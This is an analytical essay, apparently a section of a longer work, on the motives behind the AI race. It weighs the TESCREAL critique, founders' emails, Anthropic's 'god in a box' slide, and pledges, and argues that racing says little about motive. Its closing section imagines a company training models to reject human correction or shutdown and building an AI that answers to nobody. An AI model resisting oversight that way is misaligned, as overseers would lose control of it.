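Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism its "galaxy brain", because longtermism combines the other themes into one view of what the future should be like. Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people, most of them digital, could live in the accessible universe, compared with 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty. Raising the chance of that future by only one in 10^40 would add 10^18 lives on average. That is several hundred million times the number of people in poverty, so a strict longtermist would put such an action ahead of helping any of them. Building AI safely seems like an action of this kind, because superintelligence could either create that future or prevent it.

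In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan disputes that anyone acts on this arithmetic. Brennan says that philosophers in the movement treat such tiny probabilities as a paradox to solve, and that people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years has enough reason to work on the problem without counting future people. Brennan also defines longtermism more weakly than the table does, as the belief that effects on the long-term future are one of the most important considerations in ethics. Many people who worry about climate change could agree with that, but far fewer would accept the table's version.

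### The claimed descent from eugenics

In the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to influence who had children so that traits they favoured would become more common over many generations. According to Torres in the Truthdig transcript, transhumanism began when some of them asked why they should stop at the best possible humans when they could aim for a superior species. Genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, followed by talk of nanotechnology and AI, and these offered ways to change people directly without waiting generations. Modern transhumanism combined the old aim with the new methods in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

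Gebru had expected a loose connection between this history and AI but found a direct one. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on artificial general intelligence in 2007, had also written a cosmist manifesto. She concluded from his writings that he wanted to build AI to create posthumans.

That is decent evidence about Goertzel, because it comes from his own work. The rest of the genealogy is weak evidence about anyone alive. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, recommends an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, but few people would conclude that a scientist who calculates a correlation today has eugenic aims. Similarly, an engineer who hopes AI will extend human life could have got that hope from a novel or a dying parent and know nothing of its history.

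*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when the AI critics Gebru and Torres talk of millenarianism, they echo theological and ideological arguments from the early and mid-twentieth century. That resemblance wouldn't make them wrong about AI companies, and the views of the people they criticise shouldn't be dismissed because of their origins either.

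Descent would matter more if the old attitudes had survived, and Torres says they have. Torres reports that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a "noted racist". This is much better evidence than descent because it concerns living people. But contempt for some groups of humans is a different fault from wanting AI to replace all humans. Torres also says that once you start looking for these attitudes, "they show up everywhere". But in a large community that has published for decades, a determined search would find many examples even if most members found the attitudes repugnant.

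### The people and the money

Gebru and Torres have firmer evidence when they trace who knew and funded whom, both in DeepMind's early circle and afterwards. In Gebru's account, Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk and others, who started OpenAI to save humanity. Some people at OpenAI then thought it was not committed enough to effective altruism and left to found Anthropic. Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from sympathetic billionaires, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later found to have committed an enormous fraud.

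Religion News Service's *Is a Secular Religion Propelling the AI Race* (2026) draws on an encyclopedia entry by Torres for further links between the AI industry and transhumanist and related movements. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman has also put tens of millions of dollars into longevity research, and wrote that people would be the first species "to design our own descendants". Torres told the news service that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company".

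Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky is the most useful of these because a founder describes what led to his own company. It is good evidence that OpenAI would have been less likely to exist without the early circles. It also shows that readers may absorb little of a thinker's outlook. Altman took up Yudkowsky's interest in AGI and went on to build such systems, although Yudkowsky came to believe that nobody should build them with present knowledge.

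Money is a less reliable guide, because the same network of donors funds both the race to build AI and opposition to the companies. DAIR's reading list includes a Politico report on a cryptocurrency tycoon who gave more than half a billion dollars to a young nonprofit seeking strict safety rules for AI. DAIR describes this as a $665 million "TESCREAL donation" to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

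### From a network to a motive

DAIR presents the paper as an answer to the question "What motivates the drive to attempt to build it?" Torres (2026) gives the boldest answer in *The Media Is Failing Us*, a newsletter article from November. Torres writes that the AI companies began as attempts to bring about a cosmic posthuman utopia, and that profit became a significant factor only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Torres adds that every major company in the race emerged directly from the TESCREAL movement.

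This claim about how the race began fits DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic much better than Google, Meta or Microsoft, which were already large businesses when they took up advanced AI. By Torres's own account, profit matters now, so a founder's hopes in 2010 or 2015 can't by themselves explain what a company does in 2026.

Gebru says in the Truthdig transcript that deep learning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worked for decades outside this bundle of ideologies, and that companies like DeepMind and OpenAI brought them together with its adherents. The researchers who developed the basic methods must therefore have had other reasons for their work. Gebru recalls that ten years earlier, many people in the field laughed when Musk compared AI to the devil. Torres remembers that it was hard to persuade people like Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. Gebru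 suspects that Bengio later changed his mind because he talked to Max Tegmark, and wonders whether scientists want to feel important. The rapid improvement of AI may also have changed his mind.

She also suggests that longtermism appeals to billionaires because it doesn't ask them to give their fortunes to people who are poor now, and because it lets someone like Musk treat a racial discrimination case at his factory as a small matter beside the fate of humanity. This is plausible, but it makes the ideology a convenient excuse for people who already have money and power. Gebru similarly thinks Musk has been entirely consistent, because he warns of an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading AI company and then starts his own. On that reading, he wants control and would behave the same way if he had never encountered transhumanist ideas.

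Reporting on labour raises the same difficulty. Gebru cites an article by the journalist Karen Hao about Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output. One of them said that after five months he had lost his family because of the work's effect on his mental state. Gebru argues that a cosmic outlook lets companies treat such harm as a blip on the way to utopia. That may be true, but clothing manufacturers have neglected badly paid workers abroad without holding such views. Hao's interviews are much better evidence of how the work affected people than of why OpenAI commissioned it.

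Torres also offers evidence from personal experience. Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, knew several of its leading figures, and reports having held the views described in the November article. This is strong evidence that some people held all of these views together. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because Torres studied existential risk instead of building AI, and left the movement three years before ChatGPT was released. Torres has also become a committed opponent of the movement, and in *Humor and Dread* (2026) announced talks with about 15 academics and activists to found an "anti-TESCREAL institute".

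### Posthumans as extensions of ourselves

When journalists began writing about successionism in the autumn of 2026, Torres objected that the word drew attention to the wrong people. In the October essay against the term, Torres argues that most people in the movement want posthumans who are "extensions of us", meaning humans transformed by enhancement and uploading, and a superintelligence that obeys them well enough to make this possible. Successionists would instead build separate minds from scratch, which Torres compares to an invasive species released on an island. The first group often strongly opposes the successionists, so a reader who hears only about successionists might mistake their opponents for defenders of humanity.

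Torres describes the shared agenda as two steps. People first create or become a posthuman species, which then replaces humanity. Someone can accept the first step and reject the second, which Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres also defines a middle position, "extinction neutralism", which holds that it doesn't much matter whether our species survives once posthumans exist (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, 2025). Torres thinks views in the movement fall "almost without exception" between this indifference and an outright wish for replacement.

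The objection is valid for journalism. A reporter who asked Altman only whether separate AIs should replace people could get a sincere no and miss his interest in uploading his own brain.

"Almost without exception" is much harder to defend, because it implies that hardly anyone wants coexistence. Torres expects coexistence to fail, but that doesn't make the people who hope for it neutralists.

Torres cites Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of the industry, as evidence that the separate-minds version is popular. Lanier told Vox that he meets many people working in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people", and that some of them think it is unethical to have human babies because doing so might attach them to the biological world. Lanier has worked around these people for a long time, and his report is more specific than most. But like Tristan Harris's unnamed friend,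 he doesn't say how many people told him this or how many didn't.

### Do these people belong together?

Brennan's main criticism is that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of the people in it. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. They can argue only because they share some premises, for example that human minds aren't unique and that AI will strongly affect the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. The acronym TESCREAL is useful for pointing out such premises to outsiders, but an effective altruist can share them and fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

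Truthdig reports that Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. He may have meant it proudly, or as a joke at his critics' expense. Either way, his opponents had invented the label, so his use of it doesn't show that he accepted all seven ideologies.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, left-wing futurists who discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), go further than Brennan. They wrote an essay calling the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory, and they argue that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. "Conspiracy theory" is too harsh, because Gebru and Torres mostly describe open friendships, conferences and donations. But the point about progressive wings is fair, and it makes it harder to infer a person's politics from his transhumanism.

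Torres replied to doubts of this kind on 5 October 2026 with a broader definition. In a post reproduced in the essay on successionism, Torres called TESCREAL "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview" and defined a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts it. This avoids the objection that few people subscribe to all seven movements, but it makes dominance part of the definition. Torres would still need to find out how many people in Silicon Valley want to create posthumans.

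Brennan notes that many people in technology, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of these ideologies. Globaia, which supports the argument and restates the paper for a general audience, similarly says that many AI workers don't realize how close they are to the ideologies, and that the paper is about what drives the race. An engineer could absorb a worldview without knowing its name, as most voters absorb liberal democracy. But he might absorb only the premise that machines can think, so researchers would have to ask him to find out whether he also wants posthumans.

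Many of the people under this label want AI slowed down or stopped, which is the biggest problem for the motive claim. Torres answers part of this objection well. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and in Torres's summary it covers anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia, so a person can campaign against extinction in order to protect that utopia. In the Truthdig transcript, Torres says that the "doomers" and "accelerationists" share the same vision and differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to kill everyone. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, accordingly treats the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as an apparently coordinated effort by people within the movement.

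Someone who opposes AI today may still be a transhumanist. But that makes transhumanism a worse explanation of what companies do. If the same hope for a posthuman future leads Yudkowsky to demand a halt and Andreessen to demand speed, the hope can't explain why they differ. Their estimates of the danger explain more of the difference, and for a company, the money at stake might too.

The comparison with religion has a similar problem. Torres has described the movement as a new secular religion whose members were atheists looking for purpose and hope. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in doing so. Environmentalists and socialists also have visions of disaster and a better world. The likeness to religion can help explain the movement's intensity, but people with very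 different goals can be equally intense.

### Ideas that spread without the rest of the creed

A simpler belief may also lead executives to build AI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) uses critical discourse analysis, the study of how language expresses and supports power, to examine leading AI executives. The doctrine holds that technology is the main cause of social change, and that such change is inherently good and better than every other way of solving problems. In this analysis, transhumanism is only one expression of the doctrine, and longtermism can either reinforce it or supply reasons to criticise it. An executive who believed the doctrine would want to build the most powerful technology available even if he had no interest in living forever. The doctrine describes more of the industry's leaders than transhumanism does, although a study of their language can't show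 whether they believe what they say.

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, the policy analyst Nathalie Maréchal (2026) describes how parts of the TESCREAL outlook have spread beyond the people who hold it. She reports that SpaceX's pitch to investors in June 2026 relied heavily on the claim that superintelligence was close. She argues that mainstream debate now treats some of the outlook's conclusions as settled, such as the idea that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, while ignoring its stranger doctrines. This reasonably worries her, but it also means that a fund manager can buy the shares, and an engineer can take the job, because they accept those conclusions, without believing the other doctrines.

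Historical research is most useful when it shows how a particular founder encountered these ideas. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, November 2026) quotes at length from a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei. In 2007, while at Princeton, Amodei told a visiting friend about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had just read, and said that AI might surpass the human brain within their lifetimes. According to Torres, the profile also covers his involvement in effective altruism and rationalism, Yudkowsky's influence on him and his long-standing worry that the singularity could go wrong. The 2007 conversation, which took place long before Amodei had an AI company to promote, makes it very likely that Kurzweil's ideas helped shape his expectations about AI.

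Torres goes further and claims in a heading that the newspaper has shown Amodei to be a "TESCREAList". But Torres's own history shows how uncertain that inference is. Torres discovered transhumanism in the same book around 2006 and was at first horrified by the future it described. Torres was then won over by Kurzweil's argument that nothing could stop technology, and ten years later was working as a research assistant on the sequel. Torres now rejects the argument and is trying to stop the companies that Amodei and others founded.

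## Internal papers, money and products as evidence of motive

Amodei and Torres read the same book by Kurzweil and ended up on opposite sides, so what people read is weak evidence of their motives. Private papers are usually better evidence, because the writer has fewer people to impress. Decisions that require people to give something up are better still. Lawsuits have made some of the private papers public.

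### OpenAI's early emails and Greg Brockman's notes

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails from before the company existed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He was still deciding whether to start a laboratory, so the email is better evidence of his motives than most of what he has said since. But his argument relied partly on distrust of Google, which Musk was already worried about. Altman wanted Musk's support, so he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade him.

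In 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote private notes that were not meant to persuade anyone. The founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to build AGI, and they were arguing with Musk about who would control a for-profit company. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," Brockman wrote, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Fortune (2026) considered the notes the most damaging evidence for Musk's claim that OpenAI had deceived him.

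The judge thought people could interpret the notes in several ways, some perhaps innocuous, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits. The line about money is harder to interpret as innocuous. Brockman said in his deposition that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive and that "it definitely mattered", the same blog reports in *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). By May 2026 his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked him why he had not donated most of it to the company's nonprofit.

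*The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI's reply to Musk's use of the notes, prints longer passages from them. OpenAI chose the passages, and Tom's Hardware noted that the reply does not address the billion-dollar line. But the passages do contain several other motives. On a call with Musk in September 2017, Ilya Sutskever suggested that the mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" means existential risk, and "friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, so the language of the early transhumanist circles had reached OpenAI's private negotiations.

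In November, Brockman and Sutskever decided they wanted a for-profit company, and Brockman added, "honestly we also want to get back to work". He thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. He also looked forward to raising the money Musk thought nobody would give them, because this would prove that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

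Within a few months, Brockman wrote about money, control, conscience, the work itself and beating Musk. None of the passages in OpenAI's reply mentions a successor to humanity, a machine god or merging with machines. Musk accuses other people of wanting to build a digital god, so his lawyers had some reason to publicise any entry they found that did. But the case was about whether OpenAI had promised to stay a nonprofit, and both sides chose passages with that in mind.

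The notes also contain an attempt to infer Musk's beliefs from his conduct. They record Brockman's conversation with Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, about why Musk would not risk his own money or give up on Mars. If he really thought AGI would come first and change everything, the notes continue, "then why not?" OpenAI says Musk had told the founders he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. The question was fair, but Musk could have believed in AGI and still doubted that OpenAI would build it.

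### The "god in a box" slide

The most quoted internal document from Anthropic is a slide that described the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls it a "product vision slide from several years ago" and reports that it emerged in litigation. Zvi Mowshowitz dates it to 2023.

Mills does not name the case, the slide's author or the people who saw it, or quote the rest of the presentation. The slide may have come from the copyright suit that the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO brought against Anthropic over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that a fuller version of one of their filings became public on 22 September 2026, about two months before Mills's article. The timing fits, but this is only a guess.

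The missing context matters because the phrase is odd. In AI safety, an AI "in a box" is confined so that it can answer questions but can't act freely in the world. An AI that rules a utopia is not confined in this sense. The contradiction makes the phrase look more like a joke among colleagues than a considered plan, though it could have been shorthand for an AI that governs well and stays under control. Taken literally, the phrase describes a handover. It doesn't suggest merging, and because a utopia presumably has people living in it, the slide is not evidence for successionism.

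If Amodei had presented the slide to investors as the company's goal, it would be strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders once planned for a handover. If a product manager had put it at the extreme end of a list of possible futures, it would mostly show what people at the company found funny. The quoted words fit either case, so they show that somebody at Anthropic thought the phrase suitable for a work presentation, but not why Anthropic builds AI.

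A 2022 memo from Amodei to his staff is better evidence, because its author and approximate date are known. The Washington Post found it in court records, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces part of the Post's article. Amodei told his staff there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that "AGI will lead to the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". He also thought truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

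Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous. The memo is good evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears for customers, because he expressed them internally before Anthropic had released a product. It also shows that he carried on even though he thought the danger was very large. His phrase "permanent stunting" could mean a dictatorship that never ends. It could also mean that humanity survives but never reaches a posthuman future, which longtermists following Nick Bostrom would also count as an existential catastrophe. Torres would probably choose the second meaning, but Amodei's quoted words don't show which one he meant.

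### The reasons builders give

Fear of AI is a reason to build it only if someone worse would otherwise build it first. Altman made this argument about Google in 2015. Two years later, OpenAI's founders refused to give Musk absolute control, and OpenAI says he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI to start a company with a stronger safety culture. Each time, the feared competitor was different and the result was a new or stronger laboratory. The founders may have been right every time, but someone who simply wanted to run an AI company could always have found a competitor to distrust.

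China is now often the feared competitor. According to the Washington Post article, people inside Anthropic treat it as obvious that the United States must limit China's AI development. Amodei has said much the same to the government. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes a long public statement in which he affirmed Anthropic's commitment to American leadership in AI. He had a strong reason to sound patriotic, because the Trump administration's AI adviser had just accused the company of making "woke AI". The staff's belief is more convincing evidence because they had no official to placate. But fear of China can't explain why the laboratories began. Altman's 2015 email was about Google, and the feared competitor in the 2017 notes that OpenAI published is Musk.

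Many researchers also find the work fascinating. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models. In a speech published by the Vatican, Olah (2026) described himself as a scientist and said his team kept finding things that were "mysterious, even unsettling", including internal states that function like joy and fear. He also asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", which implies that he thinks commercial or competitive pressure can sway people inside the industry. Curiosity better explains why a scientist would study these systems than why a company would spend billions of dollars making them larger and selling them.

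Status is harder to document, since few people admit to wanting it. A commentator quoted by White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, argues that Anthropic "gets to sell to researchers the creation of a machine god", along with a reputation for caring about the dangers, and thinks this helped it hire many people from OpenAI. On this account, grand talk about AI could help the company recruit even if its leaders found the talk embarrassing, and researchers could enjoy feeling important without wanting to worship AI.

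In April 2026 Biohub, a nonprofit that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan support, committed $500 million to better AI simulations of the human body, Axios reported. Because this is philanthropy, it is better evidence of a medical motive than a chief executive's remark about cancer. It also shows that people can pursue medical AI directly. A company that mainly wanted to cure diseases might still build general systems because it believed they would speed up all of science, but it would have less reason to compete to sell office software unless it needed the revenue.

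### One person with several motives

These motives are compatible. Brockman wanted to become very rich, to get back to research and to treat Musk decently. Musk wanted safe AI, control of the company and money for Mars. A person with so many reasons may not know which matters most, and that may vary from one decision to the next. Someone could enter the field out of curiosity, found a company because he distrusts Google, turn it into a business because computers are expensive, and stay because he is about to become a billionaire.

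This is a problem for critics who say that transhumanism is a main reason for the race. They need some reason to think that a founder with transhumanist views would have acted differently without them, not just that he holds those views and builds AI. Suppose a founder hopes to upload his mind, expects to make $10 billion and thinks a competitor would be reckless. If each of these alone would have kept him at work, the company would exist without his interest in uploading, even though that interest is sincere and gives him a reason to build AI.

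The same objection applies to the claim that money is the only motive. Brockman's notes show that money mattered to him, but he called it secondary. If he had cared only about money, he would have had no reason to worry that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be wrong.

### Large firms and specialised laboratories

A founder's beliefs have more room to influence a new laboratory than an established corporation such as Google, Microsoft or Meta. Google makes much of its money from advertisements beside search results, for example, and a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens that business. A board with no interest in the future of the species would still want to respond. (Meta is a partial exception, because Zuckerberg controls most of its votes and can pursue projects that other shareholders dislike.)

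OpenAI and Anthropic began with no such business to protect. They had to attract scientists who could earn a lot elsewhere, and a mission was one of the few advantages they could offer. In its early years, Anthropic gave candidates a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. In a text message seen by the Post, an Anthropic hiring manager called this "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The manager was evidently joking, but a company that selects people for their outlook will end up with more believers than one that selects only for skill.

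That difference may be shrinking. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, reports Amodei's worry that new hires are not there for the mission. The headline is unfair, since this sounds like an ordinary complaint from the founder of a company that has grown rich. If Amodei is right, the original staff's beliefs are a weaker guide each year to why people work there. The race also doesn't seem to depend on such beliefs, since companies whose staff mostly came for the pay are in it too.

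### Share sales and founders' pledges

People at Anthropic have plenty of ordinary financial reasons to keep building AI. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in June 2026, when it filed confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). It published its prospectus on 26 October and sold shares on 19 November in a record offering. Fortune said in a headline that building Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" required "risky financial mechanics". AI at this scale takes so much capital that even a leader who didn't care about money would have to please investors.

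d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, sets the company's "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse against its "trillion-dollar IPO". The contrast is a reason to suspect hypocrisy, or at least self-deception. But hypocrisy of this kind would point to profit as the real motive, and so it fits poorly with the word "cult" in his title.

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. People who cared only about getting rich would be unlikely to make such a pledge. But a pledge is weaker evidence than a completed gift, and a founder with $10 billion in equity would still keep $2 billion, more than Brockman hoped for in 2017.

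The founders can give away the money without giving away control. A company they own holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, although a separate trust elects a majority of the board. So the pledge weakens the case that they are motivated by personal wealth, but barely affects the other explanations. Founders would want to keep control if they feared that investors would make the company reckless, if they enjoyed power, or if they were planning a handover. A former employee told the Post that people at Anthropic think "it's responsible to acquire more power" because they consider themselves the responsible ones. That view combines the fear of recklessness with the desire for power, and people who think this way may not be able to separate the two.

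### Spending on safety and calls to slow down

Olah's research could help people notice when a model is deceiving them, and Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. A company that wanted AI to escape human control would have little reason to pay for either. But customers prefer an AI that is honest and follows instructions, so a company interested only in profit would pay for some of the same work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with taking bold stands, sometimes "at substantial cost", and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still thinks is inadequate. The share of computing power a company devotes to safety would be more informative than the existence of a safety team, especially if the company maintained that share when a competitor pulled ahead.

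Some developers have also called for a slowdown, which someone eager for AI successors would not normally want. A few days after its confidential filing in June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower development, provided other companies worldwide agreed and the agreement could be enforced. In a July statement, senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government help with a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis replied the same day, according to Vanderpool (2026).

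Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly making an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Antitrust law therefore gives companies both a real reason to be careful about agreeing to slow down and a convenient excuse not to.

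These proposals are moderately good evidence against a wish for rapid replacement, but a company that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. The company in front would also benefit from a freeze that kept it there. Meanwhile, the companies kept competing for customers. On 9 November Anthropic released two new models, which Fortune reported were priced 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

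### Brain implants

Musk's company Neuralink puts electronics into people's brains, and its first patients have been people with paralysis, who use the implant to control a computer by thought. Many people with no interest in transhumanism would gladly pay for that medical use, so the implant doesn't by itself show a transhumanist motive, though it looks like much more direct evidence of one.

The medical trials don't show what Musk ultimately wants. Regulators are very unlikely to allow experimental brain surgery on healthy people, so a company that hoped to merge everyone with AI would also have to start with patients. The company's later choices would be better evidence. A company with mainly medical aims would work on whatever helps patients most, such as reliability and safer surgery, whereas one aiming at a merger would push for connections far faster than any patient needs, or seek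 permission to operate on healthy people while profitable medical uses remained undeveloped.

Musk has long supported merging humans with AI, and Neuralink is good evidence that he takes the idea seriously enough to spend money on it. But he presents the technology as a way to preserve a human advantage, which is a reason not to count it as evidence for successionism. His support for merging also doesn't explain why he builds AI. He could have founded Neuralink and left AI to others, and someone who thought implants were humanity's best defence might even want AI to arrive later, when the implants were ready.

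### Why racing says little about motive

It is hard to identify successionists by their hurry to build AI, because people with other motives would hurry too. Critics mention the race more than any other conduct, and ask why anyone would rush to build something so dangerous unless they wanted what it might bring. But somebody who wants profit will hurry because the first good product attracts customers. So will somebody who fears China or a reckless competitor, a scientist who wants to make the discovery, and a person who hopes AI will cure a dying relative.

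Learning that an AI company is racing should do little to change an estimate of its leaders' motives. Suppose 10 of 100 AI companies have leaders with a successionist motive. If 80% of both groups race, 8 successionist companies and 72 others will be racing. The successionist share of the racing companies is 8 out of 80, or 10%, the same as among all 100. An observer who started with a 10% estimate for a particular company should keep it after learning that the company races.

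If 90% of successionist companies race, compared with 60% of the others, there will be 9 successionist companies and 54 others in the race, and the successionist share rises from 10% to 9 out of 63, or about 14%. Racing is 1.5 times as likely under the successionist motive in this example, but learning that a company races raises the estimate that it is successionist by only about four percentage points. The next table shows the results for other kinds of conduct, with the same 10% starting point.

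| How likely the conduct is under a successionist motive, compared with other motives | Estimate after seeing it |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 5% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 14% |
| 5 times as likely | 36% |
| 20 times as likely | 69% |

The starting figure is only an illustration, and a reader who finds Torres's history convincing might start much higher. Conduct that is equally likely under either explanation would still not change that reader's estimate.

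With almost any motive, a company that has decided to race will also raise capital, hire researchers, buy chips and release models quickly. These four actions and the race together therefore deserve little more weight as evidence of motive than the race alone. If an observer wrongly treated them as five independent signs, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, an estimate of 10% would rise to about 46%.

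The ratio should also stay close to one because of how critics choose which companies to study. They study OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because these companies lead the field, and companies take the lead by racing, so nearly all leading companies race, whatever their motives. Comparing them with organisations that dropped out or never entered would be more useful, though some of those may have run out of money.

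### Conduct that would reveal more

Opposing human oversight on principle would be much stronger evidence of a successionist motive. Companies often resist particular rules, and profit is enough to explain that. For example, Mowshowitz describes a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden much state law on AI, but car makers and banks also prefer one national rule to many state ones. A successionist company would argue that people have no right to correct or shut down a superior mind, even when doing so is cheap, and would train its models accordingly.

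Richard Sutton comes closest to this in public. He opposes centralised control based on fear and warns against treating AIs as slaves, but he does not run a leading laboratory. The leading companies say the opposite, and Anthropic has to some extent acted on its statements in training Claude. Critics may doubt the companies' sincerity, as Williams doubts Amodei's denial, but such doubts are not evidence that the companies have acted contrary to what they say.

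Giving up profit to speed humanity's replacement would be even stronger evidence of this motive, because neither greed nor competition would explain it. For example, a company could turn down a lucrative product to work on an AI that owned property and answered to nobody, or its founders could leave their shares to such an AI. No leading AI company is known to have done anything like this. Levandowski's church was a private project outside his employer's business.

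Jacob Coxon's resignation is evidence of motive that cost him money. He left Anthropic over safety two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and pointed out that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That loss makes it much easier to believe that his fear is sincere. The successionist equivalent would be an employee who gave up a fortune because the company kept its AI under too much human control. The nearest well-known case is Blake Lemoine, but Google fired him, and he was defending the interests of one chatbot.
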